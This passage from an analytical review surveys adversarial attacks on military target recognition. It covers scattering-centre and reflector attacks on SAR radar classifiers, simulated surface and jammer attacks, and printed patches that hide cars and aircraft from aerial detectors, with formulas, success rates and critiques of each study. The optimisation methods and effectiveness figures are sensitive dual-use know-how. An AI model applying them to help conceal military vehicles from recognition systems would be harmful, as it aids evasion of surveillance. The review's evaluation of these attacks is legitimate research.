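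Ye and colleagues tested one, two and three scatterers against nine classifiers, using 100 MSTAR images that all nine had recognised. Eight were convolutional networks and one was a graph neural network, which treats parts of the image as linked points. They report significantly higher success rates than SMGAA when scatterers have to be on the vehicle. Part of that advantage comes from letting SMGAA place its scatterers anywhere, then deleting those off the vehicle before testing the image. SMGAA's success rate might have fallen less if its search had been restricted to the vehicle. The experiment does show that an attack designed without regard to shadows depends on them, so SMGAA's 87.2% is optimistic for anything that someone could build.

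### Changing the reflections a vehicle already has

Adding reflectors is only one way to use the formula. An attacker can instead fit the formula to a clean image, which gives estimated parameters Θ for the vehicle's own scattering centres, and then change those parameters. In principle, the altered image is

x′ = x − I(Θ) + I(Θ′)

where Θ′ holds the changed parameters. The subtraction removes the computed image of the original centres, and the addition puts the reshaped ones in their place. Ruan and colleagues list two methods that extract and perturb existing centres in this way, ASC-STA and SCMA.

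This approach can weaken a bright point as well as strengthen one, which SMGAA cannot do directly. It also avoids adding bright points where a vehicle of that type would have none. Doing the same physically would mean modifying the vehicle itself, for example by covering a corner with absorbing material or changing the angle of a plate. That may be harder than attaching a reflector, because changing one piece of the structure can alter several scattering centres at once. The method also depends on how well the formula fits a real vehicle, which has curved surfaces and echoes that bounce several times. Any part of the image that the formula does not describe stays unchanged.

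Wang Feng of Fudan co-wrote *Toward Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack With Scattering Similarity for CNN-SAR Recognition* (2025), a journal paper on scattering-based attacks that do not depend on a particular model.

*Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* (2026) combines the scattering model with stricter limits. Its method first finds the vehicle by choosing the brightness threshold that best separates bright pixels from dark ones, then tidies the vehicle's outline and allows changes only inside it. Differential evolution, the search method behind the one-pixel attack, then looks for the positions and strengths of scattering centres that most disrupt recognition. The search adjusts the strengths to keep the change hard to notice, and the radar's dynamic range, the span between the weakest and strongest signals it can record, limits them further.

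The average fooling rate across ten classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers, was 35.81%. SMGAA reached 53.7% with a single scatterer, but it was tested on different networks and under different limits, so we can't tell from the two figures how much the extra restrictions reduce the fooling rate. The reduction could well be large, because SMGAA could use the shadow, where its networks were especially vulnerable, and could make a scatterer as bright as anything on the vehicle.

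### Looking right to a viewer

A perturbation can also be "realistic" if the altered image looks like the original. Su and colleagues, whose corresponding author is at NUDT, study the conflict between this aim and the strength of the attack. Their method computes pixel changes on several surrogate models and on transformed copies of the image, without using a scattering formula. Its strongest version reduced the average accuracy of the victim models to 8.96%.

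Su and colleagues then look for the best compromise between the accuracy that remains after the attack and LPIPS, a measure that compares two images using a neural network's internal features and equals zero if they are identical. A search algorithm produces a set of compromises, none of which is worse than another on both measures. To choose among them, they run object detectors on the attacked images and find the point at which a detector begins to detect the perturbation.

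| Detector used as the check | Accuracy left to the classifier | LPIPS | Perturbation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 12.37% | 0.570 | 0.0452 |
| DETR | 25.19% | 0.431 | 0.0330 |
| YOLOv10 | 28.81% | 0.407 | 0.0310 |

If the perturbation factor is a fraction of the brightness range, 0.031 corresponds to about eight grey levels. When YOLOv10 was used to check for tampering, the attacker had to accept a weaker attack than with Faster R-CNN, and the classifier still recognised more than a quarter of the images. Such an automatic check can therefore limit the damage without repairing the classifier.

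The study also avoids a weakness of many transfer experiments, which train the attacker's and victim's models on the same images. Su and colleagues divided MSTAR into 2,782 images for the attacker and 2,776 for the victim, although both sets came from the same sensor and covered the same ten vehicle types.

A low LPIPS score does not show that a radar could have recorded the image. A faint pattern that no reflector could make might still score low, while the bright blob of a real corner reflector might score very high. Su and colleagues address an intruder who edits files and wants to avoid notice. SMGAA begins to address an attacker who is physically beside the vehicle.

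### Why Ruan and colleagues call these attacks pseudo-physical

Ruan and colleagues call an attack "physical" only if it acts before the radar forms its image. They divide the imaging process into six stages and mark where each class of attack makes its change.

| Stage | Pixel attacks | Scattering-formula attacks | Physical attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission of the signal | No | No | No |
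| Response of the target | No | No | Yes |
| Returning echo | No | No | Yes |
| Signal processing | No | No | No |
| Image formation | No | No | No |
| Finished image | Yes | Yes | No |

SMGAA, ASC-STA, SCMA and the method by Ye and colleagues use knowledge of radar scattering to choose the change, but they make it in the digital image, as FGSM does. Ruan and colleagues therefore call them pseudo-physical.

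Peng and colleagues argue that the scatterer can be added either before or after image formation, because the Fourier transform is linear and the image of two echoes received together equals the sum of their separate images. This is correct as long as the images keep their phase, but SMGAA discards the phase and adds one brightness to another. If a point on the vehicle has a strength of 1 and the scatterer has a strength of 0.5, SMGAA always produces 1.5. A real radar could produce anything from 0.5 to 1.5, depending on whether the waves reinforce or cancel each other, and moving the scatterer eight millimetres along the line of sight is enough to go from one extreme to the other.

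The error is small in dark parts of the original image and large in bright ones. Ye and colleagues sensibly restrict scatterers to the vehicle, but this places more of them in bright areas, where simple addition is least reliable.

The ASCM in these studies also causes errors because it has coordinates for distance along and across the line of sight but none for height. With the radar 15 degrees above the horizon, a reflector mounted two metres up on a turret is about half a metre closer to the radar than one on the ground directly below it. This shifts the reflector in the image by about three pixels in range, the direction in which SMGAA is most sensitive to errors. Ye and colleagues plan to replace the formula with a three-dimensional model for reasons like this.

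Lemeire and colleagues criticise the assumption that the attacker knows the radar's viewing angles and can point each reflector straight at the radar. They note that earlier methods do not properly connect a reflector's place in the scene with its place in the image. Like the fast sparse attack, SMGAA has the weakness of computing a new arrangement for every image.

The amplitude-modulation study partly addresses the objection by simulating the radar echo to check that its perturbations still work after imaging. This is more convincing than testing only the image file. But the method still chooses the perturbation by editing an image, and the simulation does not show what physical object would produce the echo.

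The objection applies most strongly to claims that a fooling rate predicts what would happen in the field. It matters less when the goal is to make a classifier more robust, as when Peng and colleagues trained A-ConvNet on SMGAA's scatterers. Such training needs examples that resemble what a radar might record, but not every example has to be physically buildable.

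## Simulations of the whole radar imaging process

Ruan and colleagues divide the imaging process into six stages, and an attacker on the ground can reach two of them. He can alter the target's response, for instance by adding a reflector or covering armour with absorbing material, or he can transmit a signal that joins the returning echo. The victim's processor then puts the change into the image.

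Because the processing is linear, Lemeire and colleagues simulate only the added objects and overlay the result on a real image of the vehicle. This leaves out waves that bounce between the vehicle and the objects, and any shadow that one casts on the other. Simulating everything together can include both effects, but then the vehicle is also a computer model and the classifier's input is entirely simulated. Li Haifeng's group at Central South University has mostly simulated whole scenes, while the Adelaide team adds simulated reflectors to real images.

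### Corner reflectors and a T-72

In their first experiment, Ruan and colleagues added simulated corner reflectors to a scene with a T-72 tank, then varied the reflectors' properties. The table gives the network's average score for two labels and the share of images it still classified correctly.

| Change to the scene | Score for T-72 | Score for BMP-2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.975 | 0.024 | 100% |
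| Corner reflectors added | 0.852 | 0.148 | 87.8% |
| Their reflection coefficient changed | 0.727 | 0.273 | 84.4% |
| Their scattering coefficient changed | 0.263 | 0.736 | 27.8% |
| Their surface roughness changed | 0.165 | 0.833 | 14.4% |

The two scores add up to almost 1 in every row. Either the classifier had only these two labels, or it gave nearly all the remaining score to the BMP-2. A two-label test would be easier for the attacker to interpret than the usual ten-label one, but it would reveal little about which other vehicles a T-72 might resemble. The test was probably also small, since all four reduced accuracies match whole numbers of correct answers out of 90 (79, 76, 25 and 13).

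*Physics-Oriented Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Target Recognition* had already reported a fall from 100% to 14.4% in 2023. Cui Jiahao and Li Haifeng worked on both papers, so this is very likely the same experiment. According to the 2023 abstract, a network called SAR-BagNet, which shows which parts of an image support its answer, first picks out the regions of the vehicle that matter most to recognition. These regions determine where the reflectors go and how large they are. A search with a varying step size then adjusts the reflectors' electromagnetic, structural and texture parameters.

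Adding reflectors alone fooled the network on only 12.2% of the images. Adjusting the reflectors' surfaces had a much larger effect, so the main result depends on whether a real surface could have the adjusted values.

### What roughness means in a simulator

Cui and colleagues describe a simulator, RaySAR, that gives some idea of the problem. Ruan and colleagues may have used the same one, as the two teams overlap. RaySAR traces rays from the radar to the scene and back, and calculates the strength of each reflection with formulas borrowed from optics. For the mirror-like part of a reflection, the formula is

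I = F_s · (N · H)^(1/F_r)

Here F_s is the reflection coefficient and F_r is the roughness factor. N is the direction perpendicular to the surface, and H is the direction halfway between the incoming and outgoing rays. In a perfect mirror reflection, N and H coincide and N · H equals 1. If they differ by 10 degrees, a surface with F_r = 0.1 still returns 86% of the maximum, while one with F_r = 0.001 returns practically nothing. A separate formula with its own coefficient covers diffuse reflection, which scatters in many directions.

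F_r therefore controls how widely a reflection spreads, and is not a height in millimetres that could be machined into a plate. Under the Rayleigh criterion, the usual rule of thumb, a surface counts as rough if its bumps are higher than about an eighth of the radar's wavelength for a wave arriving head-on, which is about four millimetres for MSTAR. Painted steel is far smoother, so it reflects almost like a mirror, with very little diffuse scattering.

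The coefficients in the formulas are also independent, whereas on a real surface they are linked because the surface divides a fixed amount of incoming energy. If it scatters more to the sides, it reflects less in the mirror direction. Roughening a corner reflector, for example, would weaken the three clean bounces that make it bright. A search that sets each coefficient separately could settle on a combination that no material has.

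Absorbing coatings and textured panels do change radar reflections, so a search limited to measured samples of real materials might still find a damaging combination. But Lemeire and colleagues note that the material data RaySAR needs is scarce. The 87.8% figure is easier to believe than the 14.4%, because plain metal might be enough to produce it.

### Changing the surface of the whole vehicle

Instead of adding reflectors, Cui and colleagues changed the vehicle itself. Their models are meshes of thousands of small faces, each with its own reflection and scattering coefficients. The attack mixes each coefficient with that of the surrounding ground:

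F_new = (1 − a) · F_vehicle + a · F_ground

A face reflects normally when *a* is 0 and like the ground when *a* is 1. Because *a* stays between those limits, the attack can only blend parts of the vehicle into the background. This resembles ordinary radar camouflage, except that a calculation determines how much to treat each part.

RaySAR does not provide a gradient, so Cui and colleagues estimated one by changing the coefficients slightly, simulating the images again and dividing the change in loss by the change in the coefficients. To speed this up, they worked on one twentieth of the mesh at a time. The search used 36 views, ten degrees apart, with the radar always 15 degrees above the horizontal.

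On ResNet50, the attack reduced accuracy on the T-72 from 100% to 16.67% and on the BRDM-2 to zero. Accuracy on the BTR-60 stayed at 100%, which Cui and colleagues attributed to the vehicle's distinctive outline and texture. When they treated one part of the T-72 at a time, the front armour had the largest effect, and the body and barrel had much smaller effects.

The training images for all the victim networks were also simulated. Cui and colleagues generated one image per degree and used 70% for training and 30% for testing, so most test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. The perfect accuracy before the attack was therefore unremarkable, and they acknowledge that the classifiers slightly overfitted the simulated T-72.

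The second experiment in the review by Ruan and colleagues appears to extend this work under the name SAR-SPA. Nine networks appear in both papers, and the T-72 results for each differ by less than six points. The review covers seven vehicles, apparently with 360 views of each. The table gives the average misclassification rate for this attack, for random changes as a control, and for two other attacks, a universal pattern and a local patch.

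| Network | Random changes | Universal pattern | Patch | SAR-SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 2.2% | 70.3% | 14.5% | 82.5% |
| ResNet50 | 2.1% | 72.1% | 29.9% | 76.8% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 2.0% | 65.9% | 19.9% | 75.6% |
| AlexNet | 5.4% | 52.3% | 30.2% | 74.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 4.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% | 68.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.7% | 60.8% | 19.1% | 65.8% |
| VGG16 | 3.3% | 14.4% | 18.3% | 63.1% |
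| InceptionV3 | 3.5% | 46.6% | 35.2% | 60.0% |
| Swin Transformer | 1.0% | 25.9% | 31.1% | 31.0% |
| Vision Transformer | 1.4% | 16.4% | 19.6% | 15.2% |

Random changes had almost no effect, so the attack's effect came from the calculation. The success rate also varied by vehicle type. On the eight convolutional networks, SAR-SPA succeeded on 58% to 99% of the images of five vehicles, but on only 31% to 50% for the ZIL-131 truck and the ZSU-234 air-defence gun.

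ResNet50 now misclassified 83.9% of the attacked BTR-60 images, although no attack on this vehicle had succeeded in the earlier paper. The vehicle's outline had not changed, so the earlier explanation looks doubtful. The later experiment added the BMP-2, which may have given the network a plausible wrong label for the BTR-60. A vehicle's apparent resistance can disappear when the set of classes or the training changes.

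A third method in the review, SAR-PTAMA, was much weaker. It fooled five networks on 18% to 34% of the images, compared with 36% to 61% for FGSM, which can alter any pixel.

### Why the transformers did better

SAR-SPA averaged 71% on the eight convolutional networks in the table and 23% on the two transformers. Cui and colleagues had seen the same pattern and suggested that complex networks overfit the speckle in the background, which makes them sensitive to changes in contrast between vehicle and ground. They also reported that more complex networks within one family were easier to fool.

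The paper's own figures fit this explanation poorly. ShuffleNetV2, a network light enough for a mobile phone, and EfficientNetV2 both failed on 97.22% of the T-72 views, while the much larger VGG16 failed on 63.89%. It is also unclear why a transformer, which usually needs more training data than a convolutional network, should overfit speckle less.

Another explanation is that transformers may make more use of the vehicle and its shadow together, because they can compare distant patches from the first layer. The attack dims the vehicle's bright points by changing the reflectivity of its surface, but it doesn't change the vehicle's shape, so the shadow stays the same. This is a guess. Removing the shadows from the test images would be an easy way to check whether the transformers then lose more accuracy than the other networks.

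Part of the gap is probably due to how long the search ran. When Cui and colleagues doubled it from 25 to 50 rounds, the success rate against Swin Transformer on the T-72 rose from 30.56% to 55.56%, while the rate against the Vision Transformer stayed at 16.67%. The shorter search had made Swin look safer than it was, but the Vision Transformer may really be resistant, at least to attacks that estimate gradients this way.

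Transformers cannot be assumed to be safe in general. In the table, the patch fooled them slightly more often on average than it fooled the convolutional networks (25% against 23%). They also did slightly worse than average under FGSM in *SRAW-Attack*.

### Switchable surfaces and jammers

An electronically controlled surface can change its reflection while the radar is passing, which gives the attacker many more patterns to choose from than a fixed reflector or coating, which produces only one. Lemeire and colleagues discuss two such designs, SAR-PeGA (Xia et al., 2023) and MIGAA (Xie et al., 2024).

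As the radar flies past a point, the phase of the point's echo changes at a rate that depends on its position along the flight path, and the processor uses this rate to locate the point. A surface that keeps flipping the phase of its reflection adds another phase change, so the processor puts the energy in the wrong place. If the surface spends equal time in two opposite phases, the reflection at its true position cancels out. The strongest pair of false spots appears on either side of that position, each with 4/π², or about 41%, of the energy, at a distance that depends on the rate of flipping. Flipping the phase within a single pulse has a similar effect in range.

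SAR-PeGA starts with a universal perturbation calculated in the usual way, then searches for the sequence of phase changes whose image comes closest to it. The match is only approximate because a switching surface cannot produce every pattern of pixels. MIGAA instead searches directly for settings that raise the classifier's loss. Both pass the simulated echo through the range-Doppler algorithm, a standard image-formation method.

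Researchers disagree about how physical these attacks are. Cui and colleagues put phase modulation in their "pseudo physics" category because the attacks start from a single still image and don't model how the perturbation changes as the target moves. Lemeire and colleagues classify both designs as simulated physical attacks, but point out that the surfaces are still under development.

The other way to alter the radar echo is to transmit a signal. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues describe such an attack in *An active jammer-based adversarial attack method against SAR automatic target recognition*, in press at the *Journal of Radars*. For the Fudan attenuation patch, also meant for jamming, Zhang and colleagues limit the energy of the perturbation during the search. A jammer doesn't require a suitable material, but it has to match the radar's signal closely in time and phase, and the other side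 might notice its transmissions.

### When the attacker doesn't know where the radar will be

A tank crew cannot easily predict the direction from which an aircraft will image their tank by radar. Even a satellite on a known orbit will image a different side of the tank if the tank turns. Lemeire and colleagues therefore object to designs that assume a known viewing angle. The problem also affects attacks on radar data other than images. In their review, Gao and colleagues praise one attack on aircraft range profiles as fairly practical to build, but note that it ignores the target's orientation.

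The objection applies less to the work of Cui and colleagues, who optimised a surface over 36 directions and then tested it at 360. Averaged over ten networks, the T-72 attack succeeded on 84.17% of views in the best sixty-degree sector and 48.00% in the worst. However, they kept the radar at a single elevation, so they tested only changes in azimuth.

The Adelaide method, SAIPAS, first posted in November 2025, looks for one arrangement of reflectors that works from many directions. It solves

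maximise (1/N) Σ L(f(xₙ + rₙ(Θ)), y) over Θ

where xₙ is a real MSTAR image of the vehicle from direction n, rₙ is the simulated image of the reflectors from the same direction, and Θ holds their positions and orientations. Each trihedral reflector returns a strong echo over about 90 degrees, so four of them facing different ways can cover a full circle. As one fades from view, the next takes over.

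The reflector model is more detailed than a single scattering centre. It sums the echoes from 15 paths that a wave can take between the three plates, with one, two or three bounces, then processes the total with demodulation and the range-Doppler algorithm. The search uses a genetic algorithm. The table shows how the results on A-ConvNet vary with the attacker's knowledge and number of reflectors.

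| Reflectors | Viewing direction | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | Known exactly | 99.2% |
| One | Known to within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| Three | Unknown | 40.7% |
| Four | Unknown | 69.1% |
| Eight | Unknown | 82.2% |
| Four, placed at random | Unknown | 7.4% |

The fall from 99.2% to 47.3% shows how much an attack's success can depend on an assumption about the radar's position. The 99.2% is also generous because the test used the same images for which the attack had optimised the reflector. The random control shows that four bright objects near a vehicle do little damage by themselves, so most of the 69.1% comes from the positions and orientations the search found.

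When the team tested reflectors calculated on A-ConvNet against AlexNet, the rate was 76.9%, higher than on A-ConvNet itself. Reflectors calculated on other surrogates transferred less well. MobileNetV2 was consistently the hardest network to fool. It had also been the most resistant to SMGAA's added scatterers, a small point of agreement between two teams that used different reflector models.

The search method also made a large difference. With the same number of trials, four methods reached fooling rates between 35.0% and 63.6% before tuning. A low fooling rate may therefore mean that the search was poor, and a better search could achieve a higher rate than any of these.

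Several simplifications could work in the opposite direction. The simulation ignores shadows, so a reflector behind the vehicle stays visible when in reality the hull might hide it. It also leaves out bounces between the hull and the reflectors, which might strengthen or weaken the attack. MSTAR has no absolute brightness scale, so Lemeire and colleagues had to choose the reflectors' strength. They set the peak of each one at half the average brightness of the vehicles' strongest points. The search can also put a reflector where it would block a sensor or a moving part. If any reflectors were placed on the ground, the crew would have to realign them whenever the vehicle moved.

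The radar's elevation varies less than an unknown direction would suggest. Only the 2S1, BRDM-2 and ZSU-234 were imaged from steep angles. For the other seven vehicles, the radar was always 15 or 17 degrees above the horizontal.

Even so, SAIPAS is a valuable outside check because it comes from another country and uses real images of the vehicles. It supports the Chinese studies' basic claim that a few well-placed objects could mislead a classifier, but it also shows that the highest success rates depend on knowing the viewing angle. The US Air Force's office for basic research funded the work, so it isn't disinterested.

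### The missing radar tests

Lemeire and colleagues still report no validated end-to-end flight test in the literature. Their current text includes a reference accessed on 6 October 2026, so the statement is recent. However, it is one team's account of the open literature, which would not include a classified trial.

Some parts of the chain have experimental support. Lemeire and colleagues based their reflector model on a 1995 method whose predictions agreed closely with measurements of real trihedrals. The combination of a real reflector, a real vehicle and a classifier working on the resulting image remains untested.

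An anechoic chamber, a room lined with absorbing material, would be a sensible place to begin. Researchers could put a vehicle or a scale model on a turntable and record the strength and phase of its echo across the radar's band, first without the modification and then with it. The difference between the recordings would show whether the simulation had predicted the change correctly, before any classifier was involved. Researchers could also use the same equipment to measure the materials and replace the simulator's free coefficients with measured values.

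A flight test would then need at least three versions of the same scene: the plain vehicle, the vehicle with reflectors placed at random, and the vehicle with the calculated arrangement. The radar should pass from many directions and at several elevations, and the crew should set everything up again between some passes so that ordinary placement errors affect the result. The researchers would have to train the classifier on separate images, ideally from another sensor, and freeze it before the test. They should report how often it fails and which wrong labels it gives.

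The variety of the images matters more than their number. With 100 independent images, a measured fooling rate of 69% would have a margin of error of about nine points, easily small enough to distinguish it from the random control's 7.4%. But 100 views of one parked tank, taken one degree apart, are far from independent. The test should also run a detector over the complete scene, because reflectors that make a classifier mistake a tank for a truck in a pre-cropped image might also make the vehicle easier to detect.

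## Experiments on optical satellite and aerial images

Researchers have got further with optical images than with radar. They have printed computer-calculated patterns, put them on real cars and filmed them from above. Nobody has openly reported a test of this kind for SAR. A camera can photograph a printed pattern directly, but the photographed pattern never exactly matches the calculated one. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, sunlight and shade alter the colours that do print, and height, blur and a slanted view remove fine detail.

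### From whole scenes to single targets

The optical work also began with altered image files. Some early studies dealt with scene classification, in which a network gives a whole picture one label, such as airport or forest. Chen Li, Xu Zewei and colleagues published *An Empirical Study of Adversarial Examples on Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification* in 2021. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022) classes it among studies of faint perturbations that exist only in the digital image. Such work showed that optical classifiers have the same weakness as radar classifiers, although mislabelling a scene does not hide a vehicle in it.

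Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, call imperceptible perturbations "utterly useless for physical attacks" because cameras can barely record them. The claim is strongly worded, but ordinary changes in light are larger than these perturbations. To simulate printing and daylight, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, let brightness vary by a tenth of the full range in either direction, or about 25 grey levels. Many of the radar attacks limit the whole perturbation to 16.

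Physical attacks therefore use an adversarial patch, which Tom Brown and colleagues introduced in 2017. The attacker can freely change the colours inside a small area but leaves the rest of the image alone. Czaja and colleagues applied patches to aerial image classifiers in 2018, and den Hollander and colleagues applied them to an aerial detector in 2020. Neither team printed its patches and photographed them from the air. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) reports a 47% loss of detection performance in the 2020 study. It presents patches as an alternative to camouflage nets, needing to cover only part of the object.

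### Calculating a pattern for a printer

The usual method adjusts the colours of the patch p to solve

minimise S(x, T(p)) + γ · TV(p) + δ · NPS(p) over p

Here x is an aerial image and T is a random change in the patch's size, rotation and lighting. S is the detector's objectness score for the image with the patch added, which measures its confidence that a box contains an object. Because T changes at every step, the search tends to find patterns that work under many conditions.

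The other two terms account for printing and photography. Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises detail that a camera would blur. The non-printability score (NPS) adds up the distance from each colour to the nearest printable colour. The constants γ and δ set the weight of each term.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) of Incheon National University in South Korea tested how much smoothing helps by placing digital strips around cars in aerial images. Without the smoothness term, the strips reduced objectness scores by 33% on average. The reduction rose to 81% with moderate smoothing but was only 47% with very strong smoothing, which left the strips almost uniform in colour. These strips were never printed, so printing cannot explain the poor result without smoothing. Fine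 detail probably disappeared when the strips were shrunk to fit beside a car in an image 256 pixels wide.

### Patches against aircraft detectors

Lian Jiawei, Mei Shaohui and their colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an tried to hide aircraft from ten detectors using adversarial patches. They trained the detectors on DOTA, a public set of 2,806 aerial images with 15 kinds of object, and calculated the patches using images from another public set, RSOD. Each patch measured 50 by 50 pixels, and they digitally scaled it to the size of the aircraft and placed it on or beside the aircraft.

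Lian and colleagues measured average precision (AP), which combines how many targets a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. They counted each detector's AP on the clean images as 100%. The table gives the percentage that remained when they calculated each patch on the same detector they attacked. The random patch controls for the effect of simply covering part of the aircraft.

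| Detector | Random patch on aircraft | Calculated patch on aircraft | Calculated patch beside aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.19% | 6.33% | 20.72% |
| SSD | 75.72% | 25.14% | 44.62% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.42% | 32.90% | 30.27% |
| YOLOv3 | 95.09% | 59.24% | 64.50% |
| YOLOv5s | 95.24% | 63.60% | 60.68% |
| YOLOv5l | 96.71% | 72.08% | 54.17% |
| YOLOv5m | 96.37% | 73.53% | 55.21% |
| Swin Transformer | 89.05% | 73.61% | 57.91% |
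| YOLOv5x | 96.60% | 73.90% | 62.65% |
| YOLOv5n | 94.88% | 83.94% | 39.41% |
| Average | 91.5% | 56.4% | 49.0% |

The abstract gives a drop in AP of "up to 87.86%". This is the gap between the random and calculated patches on YOLOv2, which had by far the largest drop of the detectors. Most of the newer detectors kept more than 60% of their AP when the patch was on the aircraft. The small drop for YOLOv5n looks like the result of a failed search, because a patch calculated on YOLOv3 lowered its AP more (75.36%) than the patch calculated on YOLOv5n itself.

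Patches beside the aircraft were slightly more effective on average than patches on it, and clearly more effective against YOLOv5 and Swin Transformer. They are also more convenient because they don't cover part of the aircraft. The table has no random patch beside the aircraft, on the reasoning that such a patch hides nothing. But a strange object next to a target might still disturb a detector, so this control would have been worth running.

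The patches also transferred fairly well. When they were made using one detector and tested on another, the average AP was about 66% with the patch on the aircraft and 60% with it beside the aircraft, roughly ten points above the white-box averages. Lian and colleagues made modest gains over an earlier Belgian method for hiding people from surveillance cameras, lowering AP by a further two to four points for six of the seven YOLO detectors and by 14 points for Faster R-CNN. They attribute the gains to using the mean score of all detected objects, whereas the earlier method used only the highest score in the image.

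Their physical evidence is much more limited. They first photographed the patches and pasted the photographs into a public aerial image, and the detector missed some of the aircraft. This tests whether the pattern still works after being photographed, but the patch was still added to the aerial image digitally. They then photographed model aircraft from several angles and distances, and report strong effects for most targets. They do not give the printed size, camera height, number of images or overall success rate, so readers cannot tell how much of the digital effect was lost.

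In their 2023 paper, the Xi'an researchers moved the pattern underneath the aircraft, because a small patch on an aircraft is hard to photograph from a distance and a large one covers the aircraft. They had also noticed that patches work better when they are larger and closer to the target, and that detectors rely heavily on the surroundings. Lian and colleagues therefore photographed a model aircraft on a black background, separated its outline, and restricted the search to the pixels outside it. During the search they placed this picture next to real aircraft in aerial images and lowered the detection scores of both the model and the real aircraft, so that the finished pattern would hide aircraft on it and near it.

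They again tested the idea with models. For an airliner with a wingspan of 35 metres, a square pattern as wide as the aircraft would cover more than 1,200 square metres of tarmac and would hide the aircraft only while it was parked there. Woo and Lee describe later work in which Li, Gong and colleagues (2025) looked for the best compromise between a background patch's area and its effect, and Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to make the digital patch look more like its physical version.

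### Full-size patches on real cars

The most informative physical test comes from Australia. Du and colleagues, at the University of Adelaide and the University of South Australia, trained YOLOv3 to find cars using 20,306 overhead images, each 256 pixels square. The detector was mediocre, with an average precision of 0.50 on another 5,078 images. Their attack on it was white-box.

The team filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. It calculated separate patches for each place, using 780 images of the street and 500 of the car park. One design was a sheet for the car's roof, 1,189 by 841 millimetres. The other, used only in the street, was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. The team printed both designs on coated paper and used a grey, a white and a blue car.

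The table gives the average reduction in objectness score. Where the last column has several values, they are for different cars or conditions.

| Place and patch | Random, digital | Calculated, digital | Calculated, printed and filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof sheet | 29.0% | 71.2% | 65.7% to 80.3% |
| Street, strips around car | 22.0% | 81.4% | 57.1% (grey), 25.2% (white) |
| Car park, roof sheet | 51.3% | 87.8% | 79.2% (blue), 49.1% (grey), 25.4% (white) |

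The roof sheets were almost as effective when photographed in the street as in digital tests, and they worked on moving cars as well as parked ones. The strips' effectiveness dropped much more. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because the strips depend on the surroundings and on their exact position beside the car, while a sheet on the roof moves with the car and stays in view.

The car park results varied more than the digital average suggests. Light may have contributed, since the patch worked best on a car in the shade. But light alone does not explain the difference, because the grey car's results in the street were nearly the same in sun and shade. Each car park result also comes from a different car, so the causes cannot be separated.

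Du and colleagues used a detection threshold of 0.5, and the cars in their car park example scored above 0.9 without patches. Reducing a score of 0.9 by 25% leaves about 0.67, so the detector would usually still report the car.

The filmed tests also had no random patch for comparison, so some of the physical effect may come from having any large printed sheet on the roof. This matters most in the car park, where a random digital patch cut the scores by 51%. The calculated patch, when printed, cut them by the same amount on the grey car and half as much on the white car. The number of frames can also make the results look more precise than they are. The team recorded 5,783 frames with patches and 1,568 without, but at 25 frames a second the patched footage lasts less than four minutes and shows only three cars.

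Woo and Lee returned to this test in 2026. Their physical results are measurements cited from Du and colleagues, not a second physical test. Their new work is digital, and in it they report average precision as well as objectness and add a version with only two strips. Without a patch, the detector's average precision on the street images was 56.22%.

| Patch in the digital image | Random pattern | Calculated pattern |
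|---|---|---|
| Roof sheet | 20.01% | 5.98% |
| Three strips | 27.28% | 7.46% |
| Two strips | 39.65% | 10.85% |

Woo and Lee attribute the drop in average precision mainly to the calculated patterns. Their figures support this for the two strips but not for the roof sheet, where a random pattern alone accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost. Random patches may look so harmful because false detections and badly placed boxes also lower average precision.

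The choice of measure also affects Du and colleagues' main finding, that strips work best digitally and roof sheets work best physically. This holds for objectness, which three strips reduced by 85.5% in the digital test and the roof sheet by 72.6%. By average precision, however, the roof sheet was already slightly better in the digital test. The large loss they measured for printed strips still stands, but the reversal in ranking is less certain.

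### Weather as a test and as an attack

Du and colleagues also added artificial rain, snow, fog and autumn colours to their digital test images. This reduced the effect of the patches by about ten points, for example from 71% to 62% for the roof sheet in the street. Patches trained for such weather were weaker than those trained without it, even in the images with weather. Woo and Lee found the same when they measured objectness scores, and concluded that training for weather was unnecessary. Measured by average precision, however, their weather-trained patches did more damage in all six comparisons. It is therefore still unclear whether patches should be trained for bad weather, and neither team filmed its patches in rain or fog.

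An attacker can also disguise a perturbation as weather. Tang Guijian, Yao Wen, Jiang Tingsong and colleagues published *Natural weather-style black-box adversarial attacks against optical aerial detectors* in 2023, and the bibliography compiled by Ruan and colleagues lists it among the physical-attack papers. An image that looks foggy would arouse less suspicion than one with a coloured square on an aircraft. But nobody on the ground can arrange real fog in a calculated pattern, so an attacker would more naturally alter the image file.

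Ordinary bad weather already harms detectors, so experiments on attacks that imitate weather need a strict control. In Woo and Lee's experiments, random artificial weather lowered average precision from 56.22% to 34.15% with no patch in the image. An attack that looks like fog has to do clearly more damage than fog of the same density that was not designed to fool the detector.

### From drones and models to satellites

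Du and colleagues conclude that physical attacks threaten networks that process satellite imagery, although their cameras were only 40 and 60 metres above the ground. Whether their result applies to satellites depends on how much ground each pixel covers, not on distance alone, because a satellite carries a much larger telescope.

The sharpest commercial satellite images have pixels about 30 centimetres wide. A roof sheet of the Australian size would cover about 11 of them, compared with 32,000 pixels in the digital version. The strips are 20 centimetres wide, narrower than one pixel, so their colours would blend with the road. Colour is usually coarser than this, because many satellites record fine detail only in black and white and combine it with colour pixels about four times as wide. The entire roof sheet is smaller than one of these colour pixels. The patches that worked from a building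 and a drone would therefore probably fail against a satellite.

Aircraft and ships are more promising for an attacker. A patch ten metres wide on or beside a large aircraft would fill about 1,100 30-centimetre pixels, or about 70 of the larger colour pixels. The Xi'an patches have only 2,500 pixels, partly because their designers expected simple patterns to lose less in printing and photography, so some of the effect might survive at this resolution.

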